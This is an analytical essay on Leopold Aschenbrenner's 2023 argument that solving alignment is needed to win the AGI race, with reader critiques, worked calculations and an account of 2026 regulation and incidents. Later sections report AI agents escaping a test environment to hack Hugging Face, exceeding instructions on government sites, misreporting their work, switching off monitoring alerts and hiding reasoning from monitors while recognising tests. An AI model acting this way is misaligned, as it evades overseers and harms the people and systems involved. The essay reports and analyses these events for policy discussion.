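# Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Want to win the AGI race? Solve alignment."

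## What the essay argues

"Want to win the AGI race? Solve alignment." is a short essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a German-born economist turned AI researcher, published on his blog on 29 March 2023. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Alignment means making an AI system reliably do what its developers or operators intend. Aschenbrenner argues that even a developer who only wants to beat China or other companies to AGI should put far more into alignment research, mainly because society will probably not let anyone deploy a superhuman system whose safety is in doubt. His argument differs from a view often taken in debates about AI, that safety slows a developer down.

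### The author and the moment

Aschenbrenner graduated from Columbia University at 19 and, according to his own short biography, did research on economic growth at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. In 2022 he worked at the Future Fund, a foundation that gave away the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried's money, until Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX collapsed that November. His next employer was OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, where he joined the newly launched "superalignment" team in 2023, according to Sharon Goldman's profile of him in *Fortune* (2025). The team worked on controlling AI far smarter than people. OpenAI announced the project that July (Mollman, 2023), and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in his interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, described the team as having just started when Aschenbrenner arrived. So he most likely wrote the essay between the two jobs. In a companion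 post of the same day, he also discusses OpenAI's staffing as an outsider would, hedging with "from my understanding".

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. That June he published a much longer work, "Situational Awareness", and launched a hedge fund of the same name. The fund lost most of its value in July 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value*). *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (Hedgeweek) reports that he is exploring plans to rebuild it.

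The essay came out during the first weeks of broad public alarm about AI. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. In an exchange with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, the chatbot gave its name as Sydney and produced messages declaring love and a wish to escape, and the newspaper put the story on its front page, according to Fortune (2023). In mid-March OpenAI released GPT-4, then its strongest model. In a pre-release test that became notorious, GPT-4 had got a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March, asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and hundreds of others signed it on 29 March, according to Mila's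 *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). Aschenbrenner's essay came out the same day.

He also cites polls without naming them. One that fits is a February poll by Monmouth University (2023), which found that 55% of Americans were at least somewhat worried that AI could one day threaten human existence, up from 44% in 2015. The same share favoured a federal agency for AI modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines.

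### Why human feedback stops working

The technical half of the argument concerns a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, which AI companies used in 2023 to make models such as ChatGPT behave as intended. The model writes answers, human raters mark them good or bad, and training shifts the model towards the kind of answer the raters liked. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones, which they usually can for a short email or a twenty-line script.

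Aschenbrenner asks the reader to imagine a model that proposes 100,000 lines of code too complicated for humans to understand. A rater can judge that code only by how it looks. If it contains a security hole, or a routine that does something the user never asked for, the rater approves it anyway and training reinforces the flaw. "If you can't detect bad behavior, you can't prevent it," he writes. Asking the model whether the code is safe does not help, because nobody can tell whether the answer is honest.

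Aschenbrenner uses the term "scalable alignment" for the task of finding methods that still work when humans can no longer judge a system's output themselves. He distinguishes this from the alignment work that most users saw at the time, which largely meant stopping chatbots from writing offensive things. A superhuman system that misbehaved might break the law on its owner's behalf or attempt a coup.

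### The argument step by step

Put in order, and with his hedges kept, the argument runs like this:

1. Whoever gets AGI first could well gain a decisive advantage, because AI would speed up science and technology so much. That should not be China.
2. Winning requires deploying the system, meaning putting it to use. Building it is not enough.
3. In many worlds, people will demand a good deal of confidence that the system is safe before they let anyone deploy it.
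4. On the current course, alignment methods will probably leave the system's safety ambiguous until very late.
5. Scalable alignment is a solvable problem, so more research could remove the ambiguity.

It follows that even someone who only wants to win should probably invest much more heavily in alignment.

Aschenbrenner sums up his argument by saying that alignment "could well be" the binding constraint on deploying AGI. A binding constraint is the one limit that holds a project back, so easing any other limit gains nothing. A company might have the chips, electricity and engineers for a superhuman system, but if it cannot convince anyone that the system is safe, more chips will not help. Aschenbrenner often qualifies his claims with "could", "probably" and "in many worlds", although the essay's title is phrased as an order.

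The first premise rests on a fear of global authoritarianism. Aschenbrenner raises the possibility of economic growth above 30% a year, which would soon let the leading country outclass all others. But in his first footnote he puts China a few years behind, adds that American export controls on AI chips might hold it back considerably, and concludes that the United States has a healthy lead for now, especially if AGI comes soon. He therefore worries less about China overtaking the United States than about American developers building a system they are not allowed to use.

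The worry that an American delay would let China win depends on Aschenbrenner's unstated assumption that a Chinese developer would face less resistance at home. If Beijing demanded the same proof of safety, the delay would not give China the win. The commercial version of his argument, meant for readers who do not care about China and simply want to build AGI, does not need this assumption. Companies in one country face roughly the same public and regulators, so a company with a convincing alignment method could go to market while its rivals waited.

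In his sixth footnote, Aschenbrenner asks whether companies will keep alignment methods as trade secrets if they become that valuable, but he leaves the question open. The answer matters to his argument because he wants a solution clear enough that there is a consensus that it works, and outside experts can hardly agree about a method they are not allowed to examine.

"Deployment" also needs a clearer definition. Aschenbrenner's examples mostly involve use outside the company, such as a board deciding whether to release a model, or a future "GPT-7" used across the whole economy. He does not separately consider a company that runs its best system only internally, where far fewer people could object.

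*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, the companion post, explains more fully why safety would stay ambiguous despite the companies' plans. As Aschenbrenner describes those plans, the companies would push human feedback as far as it goes, use AI systems to help people supervise stronger AI systems, and at the critical moment set barely aligned AGIs to work on alignment research. He thinks this might succeed, but complains that it would leave people unsure whether it had. He imagines a developer reporting that the team believes it has fixed the last model's odd failures, but that after every earlier fix the next model failed in some stranger way. A developer in that position can honestly answer "probably not" when asked whether the system will go haywire, and he doubts that people will accept that answer.

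The essay claims in one line that research could do better, and the support is again in the companion post, where Aschenbrenner argues that the field has barely tried. He counts about 300 alignment researchers, compared with at least 100,000 people in machine learning, and about seven people on OpenAI's scalable alignment team, out of some 400 staff. He argues that the effort so far would not have been enough to build GPT-4, so the fact that it hasn't solved alignment is hardly evidence that alignment cannot be solved. He calls for billion-dollar projects staffed by the best researchers in the field.

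Aschenbrenner wanted more work like "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision", by Collin Burns and three colleagues, which is on the reading list for his May 2023 podcast with the commentator Richard Hanania, *AI Alignment as a Solvable Problem*. Burns and his colleagues looked inside a model for a pattern of activity that marks a statement as true and its negation as false, or the reverse. They found it without telling the model which statements were true. This kind of check doesn't require a person to understand the output, so it might carry over to superhuman systems. The method was a prototype on the models of the day, and Aschenbrenner presents it as a promising style of research. His case that alignment is solvable rests on how little effort has gone into it, which is a much better reason to try harder than to expect success in time. Jan Leike, who co-led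 the team that Aschenbrenner went on to join, later made a similar point in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*: "Just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved."

### The covid analogy

Most of the essay's argument supports the premise that society will demand safety. Aschenbrenner thinks people mistakenly picture the world of AGI as today's world plus one laboratory with a very powerful model. They leave out what he calls the "endogenous societal response", the reaction that the technology itself provokes as it advances.

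Aschenbrenner says he underestimated how strongly society would respond to covid. In February 2020 he and others were frightened by the virus and despaired that nobody seemed to be paying attention. A few weeks later the United States went into lockdown. He expects AI to follow the same course. He sees Sydney and the captcha test as early signs and expects much worse, such as a demonstration of an AI system designing a bioweapon, or criminals using AI to break into banks. By then, he thinks, the press, employees, company boards and the national security establishment would all be putting pressure on the developer. He asks the reader to imagine submitting a drug with a comparable risk profile to the FDA.

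Aschenbrenner grants that much of the response to covid was flailing and that the lockdowns may have done more harm than good. He thinks the response to AGI will probably be a "dumpster-fire" too, and might even be totally ineffectual. But his argument does not need a wise response. A clumsy one could be enough to stall deployment, and if the lockdowns are any guide, society may err towards too much caution, which would make a convincing alignment solution even more valuable.

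This last step is shakier than Aschenbrenner allows. A good alignment solution gives its developer an advantage only if the people blocking AI systems can recognise it and then let the system through. A government acting in confusion might block safe systems along with unsafe ones, or allow both. The covid comparison is good evidence that indifference can turn into drastic action within weeks, but weaker evidence that the action would favour the developer who had done the safety work. Readers doubted this premise from the start, and Aschenbrenner claims only that the barrier is likely enough to be worth preparing for.

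### Permission and control

Aschenbrenner argues that a developer needs alignment to win the AGI race because society will block systems that nobody has shown to be safe. This is the permission argument. People often summarise the essay as making a different argument, the control argument, which says that a lead in AI is worthless if the system is unaligned, because its owner cannot control it.

Suppose a company builds an obedient system but can't prove that it's obedient. Under the permission argument the company is stuck, but under the control argument it has nothing to worry about. Now suppose the system is not obedient, but everyone, including regulators, believes it is. Nobody stops the company, and it is heading for disaster.

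The essay's argument rests on developers needing permission to deploy their systems. Aschenbrenner asks whether the reader expects to be "able to and allowed to" deploy a system with a 10% chance of destroying humanity. The 10% is a supposition, not his forecast; in the companion post he puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5% over twenty years. A footnote loosens the condition so that such a chance need only be "widely believed", which means a false belief would block the developer as well as a true one. He also asks for a solution with a consensus behind it, which matters a great deal for getting permission but doesn't affect whether the machine obeys. Near the end, he tells readers who rage at everyone's "excessive safetyism" that they should want alignment research anyway, an appeal that works only if the obstacle is other people's opinion.

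One passage, however, suggests a reason for alignment that does not depend on public opposition. Aschenbrenner writes that a reader need not believe in extinction risk to doubt that a company could deploy GPT-7 across the economy without being able to ensure that it obeys the law. An owner would have its own reasons to hold back such a system. But Aschenbrenner still frames the question as whether the company could deploy it, and does not ask what a country would gain from a powerful system that ignored its orders. He addressed that eight days later in his *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* (2023), where he compared AGI to nuclear weapons and made the case for reliable command and control separately from his warning that society would get in the way.

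## Will society block AI that is not shown to be safe?

Within hours of the essay's publication, readers were asking whether the pressure Aschenbrenner predicted would lead to the research he wanted. A commenter posting as Akash agreed that safety matters commercially but thought the market would reward the wrong thing. Customers can tell whether a system appears to do what they want, but not whether it will keep doing so once it is more powerful or could gain by deceiving them. Companies therefore have good reason to prevent another Sydney, probably with more human feedback, but little reason to study deception. Akash added that extra support is least needed for research that companies will fund anyway.

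Another reader replied that Aschenbrenner relies on governments, the press, campaigners and perhaps industry standards rather than on customers, and that together these might make it almost impossible to release a very powerful unaligned model. Officials might also have tests that make them harder to fool than customers. This is a fair reading of the essay, but Akash's worry then applies to the tests, because a regulator will approve a deceptive model that can pass them.

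A third reader expected companies to find it fairly easy to stop a GPT-7 from breaking the law, since ordinary training methods get better at preventing any misbehavior people can measure. The reader gave about a 25% chance that visible failures would force companies to work on scalable alignment, and about 50% that scalable alignment would become the binding constraint on deploying AGI. The second figure is presumably higher because a worried public might block a system that had not visibly failed.

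The same reader gave gain-of-function research as a counterexample to the covid analogy. In this research, scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, and a laboratory leak could start a pandemic. Covid drew some attention to that danger, but scientists continued a lot of research that the reader thought was far too risky to be worth doing. Society locked down against a virus that was already spreading but did much less about research that might release another, and AGI looks more like that research until it causes its first catastrophe.

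Other readers were more sympathetic. A commenter called deep, writing under Aschenbrenner's Effective Altruism Forum post, pointed out that the more safety concerns restrict a company, the more safety work complements building stronger systems, because the company needs it before it can sell them. Another forum reader warned that this depends on experts demanding rigour, officials listening to the right experts, and officials having some power over the companies. This reader thought that good rules for deployment are hard to write, that good rules for development are much harder, and that the world will eventually need both.

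### What a 50% chance is worth

Aschenbrenner's view is closer to the third reader's than his title suggests. In his fifth footnote, he argues that alignment would be "incredibly commercially valuable" even if safety turns out to be a big barrier in only half of all possible worlds. He gives no calculation, so the numbers below are only an illustration.

Let V be the value of deploying the system, p the chance of a barrier that only a convincing alignment solution can lift, and q the chance that the developer has such a solution. The developer can expect (1 − p)V + pqV. Research that raises q from q₀ to q₁ adds p(q₁ − q₀)V. If p is 50% and research raises q from 20% to 40%, the gain is 0.5 × 0.2 × V, or 10% of V. If p is 25%, the gain is 5% of V. For a system worth a trillion dollars, these gains are $100 billion and $50 billion, so the footnote's conclusion holds even if a barrier is fairly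 unlikely.

The footnote's calculation is more sensitive to the assumption that the barrier blocks deployment completely. If the barrier only causes a delay that reduces V by a tenth, the gains fall to 1% and 0.5%. And in the half of worlds without a barrier, more chips and better engineers still help just as much. The footnote supports the claim that alignment research is a good bet, but not the stronger claim that alignment is the binding constraint.

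### Alarm, and what the law requires

The public did become alarmed. In AP-NORC's poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published in October 2026, 64% of American adults held that view and 8% thought development was too slow. In a September Quinnipiac poll, discussed in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The figure was 55% in a Monmouth poll from early 2023, though the two polls are only roughly comparable.

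Legislators have not responded to this worry by requiring developers to prove that a model is aligned before releasing it. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a voluntary federal scheme in which developers can give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Section 3(c), quoted in Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), rules out using the scheme to create a mandatory licence. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) noted that binding rules would have to come from Congress. In September, Everett and Gold (2026) doubted in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November elections.

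California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand that a company restrict or withdraw a model. But neither law makes a developer wait for approval, so a company can comply with both and still release a model whose alignment is in doubt.

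### Blocked for misuse

In practice the US government has been stricter than its own order. This began in April 2026, when Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, limited the release of its model Claude Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within weeks, the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

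In June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models. The reason, according to Mills's *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (2026), was that researchers had discovered users could get around the models' safeguards. The controls ended public access to both models, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Later that month, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of organisations vetted by the government, Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported. These restrictions did not last, and by November Anthropic was selling a Fable model to the public, with strong safeguards, and offering its Mythos counterpart to approved organisations, according to its announcement *Introducing Claude Fable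 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

So officials will keep a frontier model off the market even without a licensing law, which supports Aschenbrenner's argument. But they were worried about misuse, meaning people who use a capable system to do harm, and a perfectly obedient model can still be used for hacking. If Anthropic had solved scalable alignment in March, it would still have had the same reason to limit Mythos Preview in April. The June case is less clear, because a user whose prompts get past a model's safeguards has made it do something its developer did not intend, which is arguably an alignment failure. Even so, Anthropic needed the model to refuse more reliably, which has little to do with judging output too complicated for humans to understand.

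How the government acted is also a problem for the permission argument. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June intervention arbitrary and after the fact, but agreed with Anthropic that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. The administration had been feuding with Anthropic for almost a year over limits on military use of its models, so safety may not have been the only motive. Officials finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Two months later, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* which models it covers. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said that staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, which is supposed to be independent, had been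 asked to report informally to a White House office.

If the safety standard is secret, outside experts cannot join the consensus that Aschenbrenner wants. A developer who suspects that the decision is political may also prefer to spend money on lobbyists rather than on showing that its AI is safe.

The framework also does little about Chinese developers. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) cites a source familiar with the discussions, who said that the framework works because American companies want the government's favor, and that China "doesn't care about that". This supports the essay's unstated assumption that a Chinese developer would face less resistance, at least from Washington.

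### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, misaligned AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped from a supposedly isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to break into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days and reached five customer datasets. Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to the test, while the independent evaluator METR, in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026), thought they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring it, though nobody had told them to do either.

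Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had stopped training its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. Yet at the start of September, six weeks after announcing the most notorious failure of control so far, the company was able to release GPT-6 Astra, its strongest product. Its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

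On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites, and it paused training again. Three days later it scrapped the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Zeff explained in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) that the model was more capable than its predecessors but did badly on alignment tests. It was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Beaumont in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

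This is the clearest case so far of alignment problems delaying a frontier model. OpenAI had a capable model that was not reliable, just as Aschenbrenner had imagined. The company, rather than the government, made the decision, after its own researchers objected. This partly fits Aschenbrenner's prediction, since he listed employee pressure and self-regulation among the forces he expected. That same week, Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China and meant to stay ahead, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). By 2024, Aschenbrenner himself expected rivalry to override caution.

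The delay was also short. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training, after tightening security and barring internet access. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after abandoning GPT-6.1. A barrier of that size fits the version of the footnote calculation where the gain is about one percent. Existing tests could also catch the faults that stopped GPT-6.1. Akash and the third reader had expected pressure to fix measurable faults, which is only part of what Aschenbrenner hoped for.

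A company can abandon restraints it has placed on itself. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the Center for AI Safety's organisers cited that decision in November when they gathered signatures for a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

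Public authorities acted mostly after the break-in. Fifteen states demanded more transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but disclosed only 27 incidents to the public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). He also claims that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, according to Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026). OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found.

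Bonta relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. He wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the practices and pay penalties of $2,500 per violation, which are trivial for the company unless the court counts a great many violations. He also wants court orders to change how the company works. Such an order could become a real barrier, but no court has issued one.

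Congress may go further. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) told companies to expect more scrutiny after the November elections. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December members had proposed three bills that would let the government block dangerous models. None of the bills is law. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which is close to the FDA-style regime Aschenbrenner had in mind in 2023.

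### Use inside the laboratory

The essay leaves out internal use, for which a developer needs no public permission. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is rough because it depends on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If it is approximately right, a company can already benefit a good deal from a system before releasing it to customers.

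A developer could keep its best model private and use it to build the next one, while the public debated the weaker model on sale. It could not do this forever, because most of the money it needs for chips comes from customers and from investors who expect sales. Still, a few months of private use might matter a lot if AI research is speeding up.

AI can be unsafe even when it is only used privately. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test, so a rule about releases would not have stopped them. According to the Associated Press, Bonta's lawsuit also cites OpenAI's own report, from early October, that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

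Governments are only beginning to regulate internal deployment. California's 2025 law requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but not to get permission. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group, the SI Force, set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. They also describe a draft bill, the SAFE AI Act, that would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. The forum reader who expected rules on development to be harder to achieve was right at least that they would come later.

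### Can a developer show that its model is safe?

Aschenbrenner's prediction that safety would remain ambiguous has held up well. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* presented evidence that the model was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and more likely to respect security boundaries and stay within what users had authorised. But Transformer highlighted findings in OpenAI's system card, the document that describes a model's risks and test results, that GPT-6 Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models and remarkably good at recognising tests. Monitors look for signs of bad behaviour in the reasoning a model writes out before answering, and GPT-6 Astra could alter that reasoning to hide incriminating steps. A model that knows it is being tested may behave well for that reason alone, which makes a good score weaker evidence that it will behave well in normal use.

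Micah Carroll, who works on OpenAI's preparations for severe risks, acknowledged "an important decrease in monitorability" and called for shared limits to prevent a race to the bottom, according to The Stack. The later GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but its system card records more signs that it detected it was being evaluated and, in some tests, more success at evading monitors that read its reasoning. In December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar trend across frontier models in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). These models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and the institute thinks that other methods cannot yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

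Aschenbrenner expected this sort of ambiguity to prevent deployment, but so far it hasn't. OpenAI published the warnings about GPT-6 Astra and sold the model anyway. Aschenbrenner's defenders can answer that he was writing about superhuman systems that people widely believe could destroy humanity, and that the polls were about future AI, not a product already on sale. That is a reasonable defence, but it means society may not block AI until the systems are much more dangerous than today's, and by then their developers may have been using them privately for some time.

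## What a lead is worth without control, and what control needs from a lead

Even if society allows every AI system to be deployed, a country gains little from one that does not follow instructions. Aschenbrenner made this argument on 6 April 2023 in his reply to the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen had argued that nobody can predict the risks of AI, and wanted reasoning from history instead of what he called nine-part arguments. Aschenbrenner responded with the example of the nuclear arms race.

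Aschenbrenner wrote that AGI would be the most powerful weapon ever made, because its owner could set the equivalent of 100 million of the world's smartest researchers to work on a bioweapon. He argued that the United States therefore had to beat China to it and have "reliable command and control" over whatever it built. He recalled the early Cold War, when stray geese nearly triggered a nuclear warning system. Then he asked Cowen to imagine engineers who build nuclear missiles but admit they doubt their methods for aiming them. A footnote offers what he thought was a closer analogy, putting aliens in charge of the missiles because they did well on a work test. Missiles have no aims of their own, but an AI system might behave well in a test and differently afterwards.

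In the same footnote, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe within twenty years at 5%. To reduce the risk, he called for an "Operation Warp Speed" for alignment, named after the American crash programme for covid vaccines, with private money if the government was not capable of it. In the meantime, he wanted companies to let independent auditors examine powerful models and not to deploy any that were dangerous and failed the safety checks. He opposed the six-month pause that others were demanding, because companies would spend it preparing larger training runs. He also thought the United States could probably slow down only once, because its lead over China was limited, and should save that for an emergency.

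### Is an uncontrolled lead worthless?

A calculation helps to test the stronger claim that a lead with an unaligned system is worth nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that victory with a system under control is worth 1 to the winning side, a catastrophe is worth 0, and a rival's controlled victory is worth L to the losing side. Let c be the chance that one's own side would control its system, and r the chance that the rival would control its system. Winning is then worth c and losing is worth rL, so winning is better only if c > rL.

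Suppose L is 0.3 and c is 0.2. If the rival is certain to control its system (r = 1), losing is worth 0.3 and winning only 0.2, so losing is better. If the rival has an even chance (r = 0.5), losing is worth 0.15, so winning is better even though it brings an 80% chance of catastrophe. Poor control makes a lead less valuable, but a country may still prefer winning to being beaten by a rival that is just as careless.

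The calculation better supports a weaker claim, that control can be a better investment than speed. Suppose one's own side has an 80% chance of winning and each side has a 20% chance of control. Raising the chance of winning by ten points adds 0.014 to the expected value, while raising one's own chance of control by ten points adds 0.08, nearly six times as much. If each side already had a 95% chance of control, ten more points of winning would add about 0.067, while removing one's own last five points of risk would add only 0.04. So the control argument is strongest for people who are pessimistic about alignment, and Aschenbrenner was fairly optimistic. However, his 5% also allows for AGI arriving late or not at all, and presumably for the alignment work he expected people to do, so it is not an estimate of 1 − c.

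Sharing alignment methods also has some value in this model. If an American method raises China's chance of control as well, Americans benefit whenever L is above zero, because they would rather lose to a system China controls than to one it doesn't.

The model assumes that loss of control is total, but with today's systems it is partial. A system that sometimes cheats or exceeds its instructions is worth less than a reliable one, but still worth a great deal. OpenAI was selling a stronger AI model within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in. An uncontrolled lead can be worthless only if the system can escape from its operators or overpower them.

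A superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, could give its owner a large advantage even if nobody fully trusts it. In Situational Awareness' *IIIc. Superalignment*, Aschenbrenner suggests keeping such a system in an isolated environment to do military research. The armed forces would use only the more limited technologies it invented. But somebody would have to check those inventions for hidden faults, and people may be no better at that than at checking 100,000 lines of code they cannot understand.

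In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) argues that people who want to win the race assume AI will be powerful enough to outweigh manufacturing, energy, alliances and everything else that makes a country strong. He asks why, if so, they also assume that the United States would still control it, since control is harder to take for granted when the lead is supposed to be more decisive.

### How bad would a Chinese victory be?

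All of this depends on L, which Aschenbrenner sets very low. The chapter on China in "Situational Awareness" describes a dictator with millions of robotic police, near-perfect lie detection and an army programmed to obey. Past dictatorships fell to coups and revolts, but this one might be permanent. As evidence of what the Chinese Communist Party does with power, he cites the detention of a million Uyghurs and the crushing of Hong Kong's freedoms. He says he does not know what the right values are, and prefers free societies because they can correct their mistakes. He concedes that the Party might behave responsibly abroad. For anyone who thinks permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction, L is zero and winning is never the worse choice, however poor the control.

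Others doubt that the difference is so large. In the forum discussion *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a citizen of neither country asks what their life would be like under each country's AGI. One respondent expects China to share the wealth more equally, since American productivity gains have gone mostly to the rich. Another answers that Xi Jinping opposes what he calls "welfarism", and that American voters could change course once AGI had upended the economy. Courts, a free press and elections would also make it harder for one person to seize control in the United States. These institutions seem the strongest reason to set L well below 1, though they would have to survive a technology that might let a government do without its citizens' cooperation.

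Several of the answers are really about r. Respondents point out that China has far fewer people working on how to control superintelligence, and that censorship could hide early warnings. On the other hand, a Communist Party that fears any rival centre of power might quickly shut down a system it could not command. Aschenbrenner said in 2023 that in the Party's place he would be pretty worried about AI threatening its grip on power.

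One respondent objects that hardly anyone gets to choose between American AGI and Chinese AGI, but people can influence whether China gets there six to twelve months after the United States or three to six. The calculation above leaves out this difference because it treats the chances of control as fixed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects that assumption in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he argues that the risk depends heavily on how developers build AI. If they can build it more carefully when they have more time, then c depends on the size of the lead.

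### A lead to make alignment possible

In his 2023 essay, Aschenbrenner argued that a developer needs alignment to win. The main change in "Situational Awareness" (2024) is his argument that a country needs a lead to have time for alignment. He had already hinted at this in his reply to Cowen, where he wrote that "all paths to safe AGI flow through American hegemony", but in 2024 he explained why.

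The reason is the intelligence explosion, the very fast progress Aschenbrenner expects once AI systems do AI research. He thinks it could take AI from roughly human level to vastly superhuman in less than a year. Human feedback would work at the start of that year but fail before the end, and mistakes would go from harmless to possibly catastrophic. The systems might also stop reasoning in English that monitors can read.

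The "default plan" in Situational Awareness has two stages. In the first, people align systems that are only somewhat superhuman. Aschenbrenner compares this to a smart high-school student supervising someone with a doctorate, and supervising a true superintelligence to a first grader doing so. AI assistants would point human reviewers to suspicious lines of code. Researchers would train models to be honest on problems people can check, and study whether the honesty carries over to problems they can't. Aschenbrenner had worked on an experiment of this kind at OpenAI, in which a small model supervised a larger one. It closed only part of the gap between the two models' abilities. Other researchers would build lie detectors that read a model's internal activity, or plant faults in models to see whether safety training removes them.

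In the second stage, developers who trust these systems set millions of copies to work on aligning the next generation, which then helps align the one after. The handover is the weak point, because if the first systems are subtly dishonest, their alignment research may be too. Aschenbrenner therefore wants very high confidence before each big step up, along with disconnected computers and constant monitoring in case that confidence is misplaced.

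Aschenbrenner complained about much the same plan in March 2023, but a year at OpenAI seems to have led him to accept it. He gives it "a pretty reasonable shot" for the first stage, but admits in a footnote that muddling through is in some sense a terrible plan and might be the only one available.

The plan needs time most of all. A developer with worrying test results might have to stop for six months, or move much of its computing power from making models stronger to making them safe. Situational Awareness calls this "cashing in" part of the lead. If its rival carries on at full speed, a country that starts 24 months ahead and stops for six is still 18 months ahead, but one that starts two months ahead ends up four months behind. Aschenbrenner expects that nobody with a two-month lead would stop.

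### What this does to the 2023 argument

Much of Aschenbrenner's 2023 position carries over to his later writing. He still thinks that the United States must beat China and that alignment is solvable. In 2023 he rejected both "lockdown forever" and "let 'er rip". In the "V. Parting Thoughts" section of *Situational Awareness*, he again places himself between two camps, "doomers" who want to pause indefinitely and accelerationists who deny the risks, and calls his position "AGI realism".

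His expectations about caution are harder to reconcile. In the 2023 essay, he counted the national security establishment among the groups that would press a developer to prove its system safe. In 2024 he expects armed forces to build AI into their critical systems within a few years, because enemies would dominate a country that refused. He thinks the promise to keep a human in charge will be abandoned, like the old promise not to connect AI to the internet. With a lead of only two months, he writes, the United States would almost certainly race through its intelligence explosion "no holds barred", and no laboratory has shown much willingness to make serious sacrifices for safety.

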